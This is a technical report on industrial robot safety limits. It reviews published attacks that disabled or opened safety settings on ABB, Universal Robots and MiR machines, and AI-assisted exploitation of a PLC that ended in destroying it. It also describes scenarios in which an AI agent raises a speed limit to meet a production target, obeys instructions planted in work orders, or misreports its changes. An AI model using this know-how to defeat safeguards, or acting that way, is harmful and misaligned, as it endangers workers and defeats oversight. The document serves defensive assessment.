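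The IRC5 had a separate safety board, made mostly of fixed circuits and relays that users cannot program. The emergency stop, the enabling device and the key-operated mode selector were wired to it. Quarta and colleagues took over the main controller but report no attack on this board. They kept to the robot's standard features and describe no test of a SafeMove configuration, so they changed no safety-rated limit. They found that an intruder could easily bypass the speed and position checks in the main controller's software, which is a good reason not to count such checks as protection for people.

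ABB's current instructions don't specify which component checks a user's rights. The study found that on this older controller, the main controller enforced some of them, such as the right to manage user accounts, and the software on the PC or pendant enforced the rest. Anyone who controlled the main controller could therefore turn off the login system, and could also recover the users' passwords. ABB said the way it stored the passwords was intentional, because the login system was more about keeping users from making mistakes than about security. A plant that relies on the Safety Services right should ask ABB whether the login system is still meant mainly to prevent mistakes.

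ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot designed to work beside people, has no key for the operating mode and changes it entirely in software. Quarta and colleagues studied that software and concluded that someone who controlled the pendant could switch the mode without the operator's involvement. They did not have a YuMi to test this on, but their conclusion supports the case for wiring a mode selector to safety inputs.

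ABB confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated all of them, and published an advisory so owners could update before the study appeared. According to *Rogue Robots*, an earlier report on the same research, ABB stood out among the makers for welcoming suggestions and immediately starting work on a response. Some weaknesses were hard to remove without disrupting the controller's startup.

### Safety settings on Universal Robots arms

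Lucas Apa, a consultant at the security firm IOActive, attacked the safety settings directly. In the firm's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017), he describes combining six flaws in version 3.3.4 of the software for the UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms. He assumed a network connection to the robot and no password. He loosened the safety limits, switched off the safety planes and the inputs for emergency buttons and sensors, and then moved the arm at will.

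However, Apa demonstrated this on a simulated arm, using the maker's simulator and the control program from the real robot's software. He showed that this program would accept altered safety settings from someone who had taken over the main controller, and that the safety password did not prevent this. A simulator presumably contains no separate safety processors, so the demonstration does not show whether those in a real cabinet would have accepted the same settings.

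In the maker's favour, Apa also reports that ordinary commands over an industrial network protocol could not change the safety settings. He had to take over the operating system first, so being able to send motion commands, one of the four access levels, was not enough.

The checksum on the screen changed during the demonstration, so a technician who compared it with the number recorded at validation would have noticed the change. Apa states that an intruder could have kept the displayed number the same, which is plausible because the checksum was a CRC, but he did not demonstrate this.

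IOActive told Universal Robots about the flaws in January 2017, but they were still present in the May 2017 version, and the company had not patched them when Apa published his work in August. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that, by contrast, Rethink Robotics, which also makes robot arms for work beside people, had fixed its flaws in February. In a reply printed in Drives & Controls' *Hackers 'could turn collaborative robots into killers'*, Universal Robots acknowledged that people can misuse technology but saw no imminent threat, and it did not discuss the individual flaws.

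*Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, a 2018 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes two flaws in a slightly later version, 3.4.5. Built-in credentials could let an attacker reset the controller's passwords, and a network service ran programs from any computer that could reach it. Quarta and four of his colleagues reported both flaws, although Apa and his colleague Cesar Cerrudo had been the first to disclose the second publicly. CISA warned that a remote attacker could run any software on the robot, which amounts to control of the main controller, but did not address whether the attacker could change a safety limit. The advisory lists no patch, but passes on Universal Robots' advice to restrict physical access, connect the robot to a network only if the application needs it, and keep that network small and behind a firewall.

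The next study used a real arm. Chan, Chow and Tang (2022), in *Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots*, looked at how a UR3 installs new software. They worked mainly with a simulator running version 3.14.3 and then confirmed their results on a physical UR3 with versions 3.5.1 and 3.5.4. They found four flaws:

- The robot accepted an update that the researchers had made themselves, because it did not verify who had produced it.
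- Software hidden in a false update could run as soon as an operator searched for updates, before anyone agreed to install one.
- The robot did not notice when someone had replaced or removed its stored passwords.
- A person at the screen could get the same results even if the plant had blocked the USB and network ports.

Together, the flaws let an attacker remove the safety password, after which anyone at the screen could edit every safety setting. The attacker would need a few minutes at the pendant or would have to trick an operator into installing a fake update. The fake update could carry any version number, so it could pass for a newer release, and the UR3 would then block a return to the genuine one.

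This is the strongest published evidence about a stored limit on a real robot arm. The researchers showed that they could open the safety settings, but they do not report raising a limit and then driving the arm past the old value, which would have confirmed that the safety controller had adopted the change. In the example cell, the same test would show that a visitor could reach the field containing 250, but not that the tool would then move at 1,500 mm/s beside the worker. The tool probably would, because the visitor would be using the same screen as an authorised technician.

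Chan and colleagues expect that a careful attacker could leave few or no traces in the robot's files, but they present this as theory. The UR3 recalculates its displayed checksum whenever an authorised user edits the safety settings, and presumably also when someone edits them after the password has been removed. If so, a signed record of the old checksum would still reveal the edit. The study includes no reply from Universal Robots and no fix.

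These tests and the 2018 advisory all concern version 3 of the software, which predates PolyScope 5 and PolyScope X. They do not show that the newer generations have the same flaws.

### A safety PLC with a default password

The clearest case of someone disabling a safety function involves the MiR100, a vehicle made by Mobile Industrial Robots that carries goods around factories. Its laser scanners detect obstacles, and a safety PLC cuts power to the motors when something comes too close. In *Case study* (2019), Taurer, Breiling and colleagues describe how they disabled this protection remotely.

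Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) report in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* that the robot ran its own wireless network with a default password. That network gave access to everything inside the robot, including the safety PLC, which also still had its default password. The researchers could therefore read the safety program, alter it and load it back. Afterwards the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same kind of change could disable the emergency stop.

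Here the researchers worked on real hardware and changed what a safety-rated device enforced. They did not need to take over the main controller or find a software error. The PLC had no fault for a self-test to detect.

The change was also hard to notice. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2020-10276* notes that navigation still works, so nothing looks wrong until the robot fails to stop. *Case Studies*, from the robot security firm Alias Robotics, describes a live demonstration in which a robot weighing more than 70 kg, with its safety function disabled, hit an object at 1.5 m/s. A 70 kg robot moving at that speed has about 79 joules of kinetic energy. According to Zhu and colleagues, such robots can carry up to 250 kg, and a full load would raise the energy to about 360 joules.

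Mobile Industrial Robots acknowledged the flaw in *PSA-007* (2021), which explains that robots shipped since June 2020 have a unique password for the safety PLC, given to the buyer on paper. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves, so when Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as fixed, this is true of an older robot only if its owner has done so. An assessor who finds a robot from 2019 should ask when somebody last changed its password.

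The example cell has the same weak point. If the integrator leaves the default password on the safety PLC between the gate and the arm, an intruder can reprogram the PLC so that opening the gate no longer stops the arm, without changing the robot's own limits or checksum.

### Two Universal Robots warnings from 2026

Universal Robots published two warnings about PolyScope 5 in spring 2026. The company does not say in either warning that anyone could alter safety limits.

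Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026), dated 24 March, covers versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0. In internal testing, the company found network services running that the screen listed as disabled. Certain services also accepted remote commands while a person was moving the arm with the pendant, when the robot should have refused them. The remote control setting therefore did not reliably block remote commands in these versions.

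The danger arises only if somebody has opened network ports that are closed when the robot leaves the factory, another computer connects and commands a movement, and a person is within reach of the arm. Universal Robots considers this unlikely and had no reports of it from customers, but warns that it could cause serious injury. If the arm has an enabling device, the technician is probably holding it at that moment, and their grip may allow the unexpected movement. Letting go should stop the arm. The notice describes no change to the speed limits, so the manual reduced speed limit of 250 mm/s should still apply on robots that have it.

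Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153*, published on 11 May 2026, describes a more serious security flaw in every PolyScope 5 version before 5.25.1. The flaw is in the Dashboard Server, the service that can also set the operating mode. If the Dashboard Server is switched on, anyone who can reach it over the network can run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The company credits Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty with finding and reporting the flaw. Version 5.25.1 fixes it, along with the faults in the March notice.

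The flaw gives an intruder control of the main controller, but it is unknown whether it also exposes the limits. Universal Robots mentions a compromised controller but not the safety configuration. According to CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), an intruder could bypass authentication and run code. Mens told SecurityWeek, in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, that the least severe outcome is complete control of one arm, which may endanger people, and that an intruder might then take over a whole fleet. She was describing the Linux computer that runs the robot's applications. Whether an intruder there could also replace the 250 depends on whether the safety controller itself checks the safety password. Apa's simulation is a reason to ask Universal Robots about this.

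The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. The score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much control over data and software they gain. It does not account for injuries, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether a safety limit is at risk. The MiR flaw, which was shown to stop a robot from braking for obstacles, also scored 9.8, as did the missing login that CISA reported in 2018.

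Universal Robots suggests that plants that cannot update at once switch off the Dashboard Server if nobody uses it. But the March notice warns that in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, services may keep running after somebody has switched them off. It does not name the services, so a plant with one of these versions should not rely on the switch alone. The robot's firewall worked correctly throughout, so closing the port there, or limiting it to a few trusted computers, is the safer stopgap.

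CISA had received no reports of attacks using this flaw when it was disclosed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), a vulnerability tracker entry last updated on 31 May, describes the flaw as exploited in real attacks. That claim deserves little weight without a named incident to support it.

### Attacks on real plants

The best-known real attack on safety controllers outside robotics is Triton, in which intruders reached the Triconex safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in 2017. These controllers shut down the process when it becomes dangerous, much as a robot's safety controller stops an arm. According to an analysis by the blogger samvartaka (2018), the security firm FireEye reported that the attackers had remote access to a Windows PC on which engineers programmed the controllers. The equivalent in a robot cell would be the PC with RobotStudio.

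According to published accounts of the incident, a key switch on the controllers was in the position that allows programming, so the attackers could load their own code without anyone at the cabinet. Redundant processors in some of the controllers found a mismatch in their programs, and those controllers registered a fault and shut the plant down. The owner then investigated and discovered the intrusion. The processors would presumably have missed the change if it had been made cleanly in all of them.

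Triton shows that some attackers will make the effort to reach a safety-rated device, but not that they could then have caused a disaster. As samvartaka argues, a plant has other protections, such as blast dampers, enclosures, alarms and emergency procedures, and an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the site to defeat them all. This applies only partly to a robot cell. If somebody raises the limit in the worker's zone, the fence still protects people outside, but the worker collecting parts has no second layer of protection.

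IOActive (2026) describes a more recent case in which intruders loaded an altered project into a PLC with the same tools that engineers use every day, without needing to exploit a flaw. The normal control logic kept working, but the change overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits and disabled the shutdown and alarm logic, so the operators would not learn of a dangerous state. IOActive does not identify the PLC as safety-rated, but someone with an engineer's login could use the same method in a robot cell.

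### Who has to protect the robot

Researchers and robot makers disagree about who is responsible for preventing such attacks. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that makers are not held accountable for security and shift the burden to the people who use the robots. He is affiliated with Alias Robotics, which benefits commercially if factories worry about robot security, but his criticism should still be answered on its merits.

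The makers answer that robots belong on protected networks. Universal Robots says it does not design its robots for direct access from the internet, and tells owners that a robot's security depends on their network's security. This makes practical sense because robots stay in service for many years and factories put off updates to avoid expensive stoppages. Quarta and colleagues cite a FANUC executive's estimate of up to $20,000 in lost profit per minute. Factories may take a long time to install even a promptly released patch, and a well-separated network protects the robot in the meantime.

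Mens told SecurityWeek that robot networks are seldom public but are often flat, meaning that any computer on them can reach any other, so one infected laptop can reach every arm. Quarta and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists, but only 20 replied, more than half of them academics, so the percentages are rough. Of those who replied, 30% had robots accessible from the internet, and 28% had no access control on the robot's controller. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the ABB study, traces the problem to older designs that treat every component and network as trustworthy.

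Network protection is necessary, as the makers insist, but two of the cases also show that it cannot replace checks missing inside the robot. A firewall between the office and the factory would not have protected the MiR100, which ran its own wireless network, or the UR3, which an attacker could tamper with through its screen or a USB drive. Owners can close ports and lock doors, but only the maker can add a check on who produced an update.

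Researchers have not always made it easy for manufacturers to cooperate. According to Alias Robotics' *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, the firm sent Mobile Industrial Robots five reports of critical flaws in May 2020 with a 20-day deadline, which the firm itself called short. In that time the manufacturer would have had to write a fix, test it on a machine that can injure people, and get it to customers. Alias Robotics complained that the manufacturer's customer service did not respond to critical safety and security requests, and that it was unclear which software versions were in use.

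Universal Robots handles security flaws somewhat better than it did in 2018. The advisory that year offered only protective measures. In 2026 the company had a patch ready when it disclosed the Dashboard Server flaw, and it now ships its robots with the network ports closed. It also found the fault behind the March notice in its own tests.

### How far the evidence reaches

The cases differ in how close anyone came to a safety-rated limit.

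| Case | Access needed | Control of the main controller | Change to a safety-rated limit or function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB IRC5, 2017 | Network, no login | Yes, on a real robot | None reported |
| Universal Robots version 3.3.4, 2017 | Network, no login | Yes, in a simulator | Yes, but only in a simulator |
| Universal Robots version 3.4.5, 2018 advisory | Network; no login for the more serious flaw | Possible, according to CISA | Not addressed |
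| UR3, 2022 | The pendant, or a deceived operator | Yes, on a real arm | Settings opened without the password; no test of the arm beyond an old limit |
| MiR100, 2019 | The robot's wireless network and default passwords | Not needed | Yes, on a real robot |
| PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1, 2026 | Network, with the Dashboard Server on | Yes, according to the maker | Not addressed |
| PolyScope 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, 2026 notice | Network, with ports opened by a user | Unwanted movement only | Not addressed |

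Assessors should therefore plan for an intruder who controls the main controller, since researchers have achieved that on different makes and by different routes. There is much less evidence that an intruder can get from the main controller to the safety limit. In the one robot case where researchers demonstrably switched off a safety function on real hardware, they needed only a default password. Changing the passwords on the safety PLC and the robot takes little effort and would have prevented the most dangerous result in the table.

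The table also reflects what researchers could obtain. Universal Robots offers its simulator for download, and ABB included the controller's software in a publicly available package, whereas KUKA and COMAU supplied theirs only to customers. Quarta and colleagues spent around $75,000 on their robot and its installation, and found used ABB arms with controllers for between $13,000 and $35,500. At those prices, few teams will risk driving an arm until it breaks, so the most dangerous experiments tend to be only described or simulated.

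Counts of known flaws have the same bias, because they rise with testing even when the robots have not become less secure. Another entry in Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* records that Universal Robots arms had five reported vulnerabilities before the company tested them and more than 80 afterwards. Chan and colleagues later counted 92 entries for the UR3 in a public database. Of these, 81 concerned unpatched parts of the Linux system and only 11 concerned the robot's own software.

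None of these tests involved a FANUC controller or an attempt to alter a SafeMove configuration, so they don't show that either would resist an attack. Buyers should not treat a short list of published flaws as a sign of quality. A plant that uses these robots should follow the makers' current security advisories. For the example cell, it could also have specialists use a spare controller with no arm attached to test whether someone who controls the main controller can replace the 250.

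## What an AI system running the robot could reach

An AI controller may not need to find a flaw or an unchanged password, as the intruders in these tests did, because the robot's owner gives it access on purpose. The owner's choice among the four access levels mainly determines whether the AI could raise the 250 mm/s speed limit in the worker's zone.

### Motion commands only

An AI controller can connect to FANUC's robots in several ways to send them motion commands. Packaging World's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI Through Collaboration with Google* lists drivers for ROS, a widely used open platform for robot software, along with support for Python and fast interfaces for external control. According to The Robot Report, FANUC says it has shipped more than 1,000 robots for AI-related uses since December 2025.

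FANUC has also used Google's Gemini Enterprise to develop an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps. According to FANUC, the agent takes spoken or typed orders, relates them to camera images and assesses the situation on the shop floor, so users no longer have to teach the robot in the conventional way. For its May 2026 show, FANUC announced a demonstration in which the agent would run collaborative and ordinary industrial robots as a single cell. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the agent could reach the DCS settings.

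Other links come from third parties. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. One, described in Glama's *universal-robot-mcp*, lets an AI assistant read the state of a Universal Robots arm and move its joints or tool. The advertised safety limits and collision detection are features of the add-on software and do not replace the robot's safety controller.

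In the example cell, an AI controller with motion commands could request a speed of 1,500 mm/s in the worker's zone, but the safety controller would stop the arm. The AI controller could not change the limit unless the command interface had a flaw, and ordinary commands were not enough in Apa's simulated attack.

An AI system could still hurt someone while staying within the limits. At 240 mm/s, the arm could push the sharp edge of a metal part towards the worker's face, or drop the part on their hands. An integrator who assessed the cell for one fixed program may not have considered these movements. A plant that replaces the program with an AI controller should therefore repeat the risk assessment, even if every limit stays the same.

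*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, notes that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a dangerous movement. Filtering the AI model's instructions for harmful language can therefore miss dangerous ones. The survey recommends checking planned actions against physical constraints and adding hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. A robot's safety controller already does some of this if its limits are set correctly.

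An AI controller could also lead someone to change a safety limit that it cannot access itself. If it repeatedly drives the arm too fast into a speed-limited zone, the arm will keep stopping, and a technician under pressure to restore production may raise the limit.

### Control of the main controller

An AI system that can change programs and files gets much closer to the safety configuration. Glama's *ABB RobotStudio MCP Server* describes a third-party link that connects AI models to both real and simulated robots. The link offers more than 50 functions, including rewriting RAPID programs, setting signals, turning on the motors, starting a program and writing files to the controller.

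None of the listed functions mentions SafeMove, loads a safety configuration or restarts the controller, so an AI model limited to them could not follow ABB's normal procedure for changing the 250 mm/s limit. It is unclear whether the model could change the limit by writing files, because that depends on which component checks the user's rights.

An AI system running the robot could interfere with the protection around the limit more easily than with the limit itself. If asked to tidy up the robot's code, it could accidentally break the RAPID program that reports the checksum to the safety PLC. If the safety PLC uses an ordinary signal from the robot to decide when a limit applies, the AI system could also switch that signal.

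The list of functions may not limit what an agent can do, because many agents can also run commands on the PC they work from. Such an agent could write its own program and connect to the robot with the same login. An assessor should therefore check what the login permits and what the PC can reach over the network. For the ABB link, the login's permissions are those of the Default User account unless the link's owner enters another account.

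Agents have already written and run robot programs in simulation. For *Automating Flexible Manufacturing*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Zhou (2026) connected an agent to RobotStudio through MCP. The agent wrote RAPID programs, loaded them into a virtual controller, ran them and corrected its errors. It needed six rounds of correction on the first task but got the fifth task right on the first attempt. Zhou did not try the programs on a physical robot, citing safety constraints and limited access to production equipment.

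### Engineering tools with safety credentials

An AI system is an authorised user if its ABB account has all the rights needed to load a safety configuration and restart the controller. It could write the 1,500 mm/s limit from RobotStudio and put it into effect, and the controller could not distinguish it from a technician. A stronger password or a digital signature would not prevent this if the owner had given the AI system the password or the signing key.

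On a FANUC robot, the agent would probably need a person to enter the code at the pendant. On a Universal Robots arm, it would need the Safety password and a way to operate the safety menu. It is unclear whether PolyScope X lets software operate that menu.

That question has become more pressing since Universal Robots began testing AI agents on its own robot arms. The tests use the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for AI agents that operate physical equipment. The American AI company Anthropic opened MHS to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that it works with other companies' AI models as well as Anthropic's Claude.

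*Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots*, published by Universal Robots, describes connecting a Claude agent to four arms through PolyScope X. The agent found the arms, set them up and ran them as one cell that passed objects from arm to arm. Universal Robots calls this a proof of concept and says its own safety architecture keeps full control beneath the agent. This suggests that the safety controller would stop an arm that exceeded its limits, but it leaves open whether the agent could change those limits while setting up an arm. An assessor should ask Universal Robots about this and check whether the Safety password is in any file the agent can read.

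MHS adds a second set of limits. Anthropic says the software for each device produces a reference file listing what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The user supplies this information in ordinary language, alone or in conversation with an agent. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a file that restricts the speed and angles of a heavy arm.

These limits could stop an agent before the safety controller has to act. But if the user forgot to mention the worker's zone, the file might allow 1,500 mm/s there, and only the safety controller would hold the tool to 250 mm/s. Anthropic and its research partner are still validating the safety design, according to Strands Agents, a project that is adding support for MHS. A plant should not relax the robot's own limits just because an MHS file contains stricter ones.

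### Assistants, remote platforms and physical access

Robot makers' programming assistants have less direct access than these agents. ABB announced one for RobotStudio that gives step-by-step guidance based on the company's manuals. According to ABB's *Robot Programming Made Faster, Easier, and More Accessible*, it cannot program a robot entirely by itself. ABB does not mention SafeMove in either description. The German company KUKA says its iiQWorks.Copilot runs on the engineer's computer rather than on the robot controller, so the engineer can check the output before using it.

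An assistant that cannot change a safety limit directly can still influence it through the person who follows its advice. A technician might ask why the arm keeps stopping at the border of the worker's zone, and the assistant might answer that the limit is too low. Assistants are also entering safety engineering. Fraunhofer IKS's *Automated safety verification for industrial robots* mentions an AI agent that helps developers identify and implement safety concepts. The person who approves such work needs to understand it well enough to recognize when to reject it.

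An AI system might also reach safety settings through a remote platform. ABB's RobotStudio Cloud lets users open, change and share robot programs from anywhere, but ABB's short description does not cover safety settings. If a remote maintenance company uses an AI agent, the agent has whatever rights the company's account has. The plant should ask whether the company uses one before it gives the account the Safety Services right.

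An AI system can also ask a person to take a step that software cannot take. A message such as "restart the controller to finish the update" would look routine.

The table shows which AI systems and platforms could reach the safety settings, according to the published descriptions.

| System | What it does | Are safety settings within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| ABB's RobotStudio assistant | Answers questions and guides programming | Not stated; ABB describes only guidance |
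| KUKA's iiQWorks.Copilot | Produces output on the engineer's computer | Unclear; the engineer can check the output first |
| FANUC's Gemini agent | Operates robots from spoken or typed orders | Unclear |
| Third-party link to Universal Robots arms | Reads the arm's state and moves it | No such function described |
| Third-party link to ABB robots | Changes programs, signals and files | No such function listed; the effect of writing files is unclear |
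| Claude agent in Universal Robots' test | Finds, sets up and runs four arms | Not stated |
| ABB's RobotStudio Cloud | Lets people change programs remotely | Not stated |

### How well AI can attack industrial controllers

An AI system without safety credentials might try to get past the controller's protections, either on its own or at an intruder's direction. In the closest published experiment, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude in 2026 to attack a PLC made by WAGO. They already had a working attack on a similar WAGO model, based on a known flaw, and wanted to adapt it to this one. Claude had analysis tools and a connection to the real device.

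The attack worked and let the researchers run their own code on the PLC without a password. But Claude followed many false leads, and the researchers had to switch to a more capable version, point it to the relevant part of the software and help it interpret the code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI model fees. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI.

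Once the attack worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two versions that sent messages from the PLC. The researchers then asked it to extend the attack into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. One of its attempts overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the PLC.

The experiment is weak evidence of whether Claude could have raised the limit on a robot, because Forescout does not describe the PLC as safety-rated and the researchers started with a known flaw and a working example. Their earlier work used the same flaw in a scenario where an attacker could override a movable bridge's safety system, but this took substantial expertise. The new result suggests AI may eventually reduce the expertise required.

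The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models with less human help. In one of its simulated networks, Cooling Tower, a model must complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, although AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks. A newer version was the first model to succeed, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

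With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI describes its test networks as small and undefended, and the models start with access to them. Success there does not show that a model could get through a well-protected factory network, or move from a main controller to a safety controller. Still, a later version of the same model succeeded where an earlier one failed, so a plant should not base a long-term decision on what current models cannot do.

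Attackers often have easier options. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes attacks on US water companies whose PLCs could be reached from the internet. The attackers changed network addresses and set passwords, and several companies could no longer monitor their equipment.

None of these tests and attacks involved an AI system changing a robot's safety-rated limits, and no such case appears in the makers' accounts of their agents. The nearest recorded harm is the destroyed PLC, described in OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no AI system has changed these limits, because a factory that discovered such a change would have little reason to publish it.

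### Attack, obstruction or mistake

If an AI system raised the speed limit in the worker's zone to 1,500 mm/s, plant staff would need to know why, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

An outsider could cause the change by stealing the agent's login, or by placing instructions in something the agent reads, such as a work order or a label in front of its camera. The plant needs the usual defences of up-to-date software, separate networks and accounts with few permissions. It also has to control who can give the agent instructions, and ensure that the agent does not obey instructions it finds in outside text.

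The agent could also raise the speed limit because the limit slows its task. If a manager told it to produce more parts per hour, raising the limit from 240 mm/s to 1,440 mm/s would cut the time it takes to cross one metre of the worker's zone from about 4.2 seconds to 0.7 seconds. Universal Robots' staff gave their agent a similar task when they asked it to improve the flow of work between the four arms, but they report no attempt to change a limit. AI agents acted on real systems without authorisation several times in 2026, and DataCentreNews UK reports that AISI attributed one such incident in its own tests to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

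Firewalls and strong passwords do not stop an agent with a valid login from changing the safety settings. Withholding the agent's right to load a safety configuration is much more reliable than telling it to leave the settings alone, because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. If the agent proposes a higher limit, someone whose job does not depend on the number of parts produced should decide.

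The agent might restore the wrong backup, enter the wrong tool length or edit the wrong robot by mistake, even with no attacker and no conflict with its task. Forescout considers a wrong action by an authorised agent a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack a controller. Anthropic reports that researchers in a laboratory at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. In a robot cell, an agent could similarly mistake a justified safety stop for a wrong setting and change the limit.

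Testing is the main remedy for mistakes. Zhou found that simulation caught errors that earlier checks of the code missed, such as movements beyond the range of a joint. But a simulation that leaves out the worker cannot show that the worker's zone is too small. A person still has to validate the configuration on the real robot, and the agent's report that a test succeeded should not count as evidence.

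A plant can still use AI to prepare safety settings. On ABB robots, an agent without the right to load a configuration can draft one for a technician to load. The technician should compare the full list of settings with the last signed report, because the agent's summary of its changes could omit an important one.

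## Whether a changed setting would be noticed

Comparing a robot's configuration with the last signed report reveals a change only when someone makes the comparison. Suppose someone raises the speed limit in the worker's zone from 250 mm/s to 1,500 mm/s on Monday night, and a safety engineer finds the new checksum on Friday morning. The plant could truthfully record the change as detected, but the worker would already have spent three days collecting parts beside a tool with the wrong speed limit.

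An assessor who calls a change "undetected" should state who or what failed to detect it, how long it lasted, and whether anyone entered the zone during that time. A safety PLC may fail to detect a change because nobody programmed it to compare checksums, while a worker facing the same change sees at once that the tool is faster but assumes that somebody approved it.

If a plant compares checksums at regular intervals, a change made at a random time lasts half an interval on average before the next comparison. With weekly comparisons, that is 3.5 days, or 70 entries if a worker enters the zone 20 times every day. With yearly comparisons, it is about six months, or about 3,650 entries. If the person comparing the checksums misses a difference half the time, the weekly average rises to 10.5 days, or 210 entries. A PLC that compares the checksums before every automatic start can reduce the number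 of entries before detection to zero.

### Traces that a change leaves

| Trace | Who sees it | Is it automatic? | Does it pass through the main controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart and lost production | Operators; the production office | Yes | No, the arm visibly stands still |
| Alarms and warnings | Whoever has the teach pendant | Yes | Probably |
| Log entries | Whoever reads the log | The controller writes them, but a person must read them | Probably |
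| Changed checksum | A person, PLC or monitor that compares it | Only with a PLC or monitor | Usually |
| Report that differs from the signed one | Whoever compares the two | No | Probably, because the robot supplies the current values |
| Different motion | The worker and operators | No | No, people see the arm itself |

A restart alone is weak evidence of tampering because robots restart for many ordinary reasons, and someone who waits for a planned stop to change a setting causes no extra restart. The time of the restart is more useful if a separate production system records when the robot stood still, because a reviewer can compare those times with the list of approved changes. Hostile software on the main controller could not erase that record.

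Alarms mostly reveal unfinished changes. On a FANUC robot, the person changing a limit clears the resulting alarms by applying the new limit and cycling the power. On an ABB robot, the warning about an unlocked configuration presumably disappears once somebody ticks Locked. ABB also warns that editing a configuration file with anything except RobotStudio makes the file invalid, and that the robot cannot run with an invalid file. An edit would therefore stop production only if it was made with another tool.

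According to Universal Robots' *C203 PolyScope detected a mismatch between the shown and (to be) applied*, PolyScope continuously checks that the displayed safety values match those in force. This could catch a half-applied change, but after a normal edit both values are 1,500 and the check passes. The company suggests checking the software versions, reloading the installation or rebooting to clear the error. These steps could also remove evidence of tampering, so a technician should write down the checksum first.

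Loosening a limit can reduce the number of alarms. FANUC says that a changed zone can leave the arm outside its permitted workspace after a restart, which raises an alarm. Enlarging the workspace does not cause this. A sudden drop in safety stops is therefore worth investigating. If the example arm used to stop at the border of the worker's zone several times a week and no longer does, someone may have corrected the program or raised the limit.

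Logs can help to tell these explanations apart. ABB recommends reading the log after an edit to confirm that it contains only the expected changes. But FANUC's normal setting stores only three reports, so three later changes push out the report of the one that raised the limit, and PolyScope X keeps its audit log for only 90 days. A plant can solve both problems by having another computer collect the entries as they appear. These copies would also survive if an intruder later took over the main controller and deleted the originals.

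Whether the arm moves differently depends on its program. Suppose the program commands 1,500 mm/s everywhere, and SafeMove Assistant slows the tool in the worker's zone. The assistant follows the new limit, so crossing one metre of the zone takes about 3.5 seconds less, even though nobody has edited the program. If a 60-second cycle includes two such crossings, the cycle shortens to about 53 seconds, which a production system would record.

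If the program itself commands 240 mm/s in the zone, raising the speed limit makes no visible difference. Small increases are also hard to see. A new limit of 300 mm/s would shorten each crossing by only 0.7 seconds.

### Checks that do not rely on the robot's own report

An intruder might falsify what the robot displays. The display can also be wrong when there is no intruder, as the March 2026 notice from Universal Robots showed. Physical tests avoid this problem because they measure what the arm does.

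A tester has to try to exceed the old speed limit in automatic mode, with nobody in the cell. ABB recommends using a program that commands a speed slightly above the limit. SafeMove Assistant must be off during the test, as it must be during validation. Measuring the arm's speed during normal production is not enough, because a tool moving at 240 mm/s is within both the old limit and the new one.

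The tester could place two light barriers half a metre apart inside the zone and connect them to a separate timer. If the program commands 300 mm/s, which is above the 250 mm/s limit, the safety controller should stop the arm before it reaches the second barrier. If the arm gets there after about 1.7 seconds, the limit is not in force. RobotStudio can also display speeds, but those figures come from the robot. ABB also has the tester check the elbow and the other monitored points on the tool, because the limit could work at the tip but not elsewhere.

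A stop does not fully prove that the safety controller caused it, because hostile software on the main controller could in principle stop the arm at the old limit and display an ordinary violation message. If the integrator has connected the safety controller's violation signal to the safety PLC over a safety-rated network, the tester can check that this signal also changed.

Driving the arm to the border of the zone reveals changes that leave the number 250 untouched. The plant can mark on the floor where the arm triggered the check at validation. If someone has since moved the border by 100 mm, the arm will trigger the check 100 mm from the mark. To catch a wrong tool shape, ABB has the tester rotate the tool so that different parts of it cross the border of a forbidden zone. ABB suggests writing RAPID programs for such tests, which makes them quick to repeat. The plant should keep a copy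 of these programs outside the robot, because anyone who controls the main controller could alter the originals.

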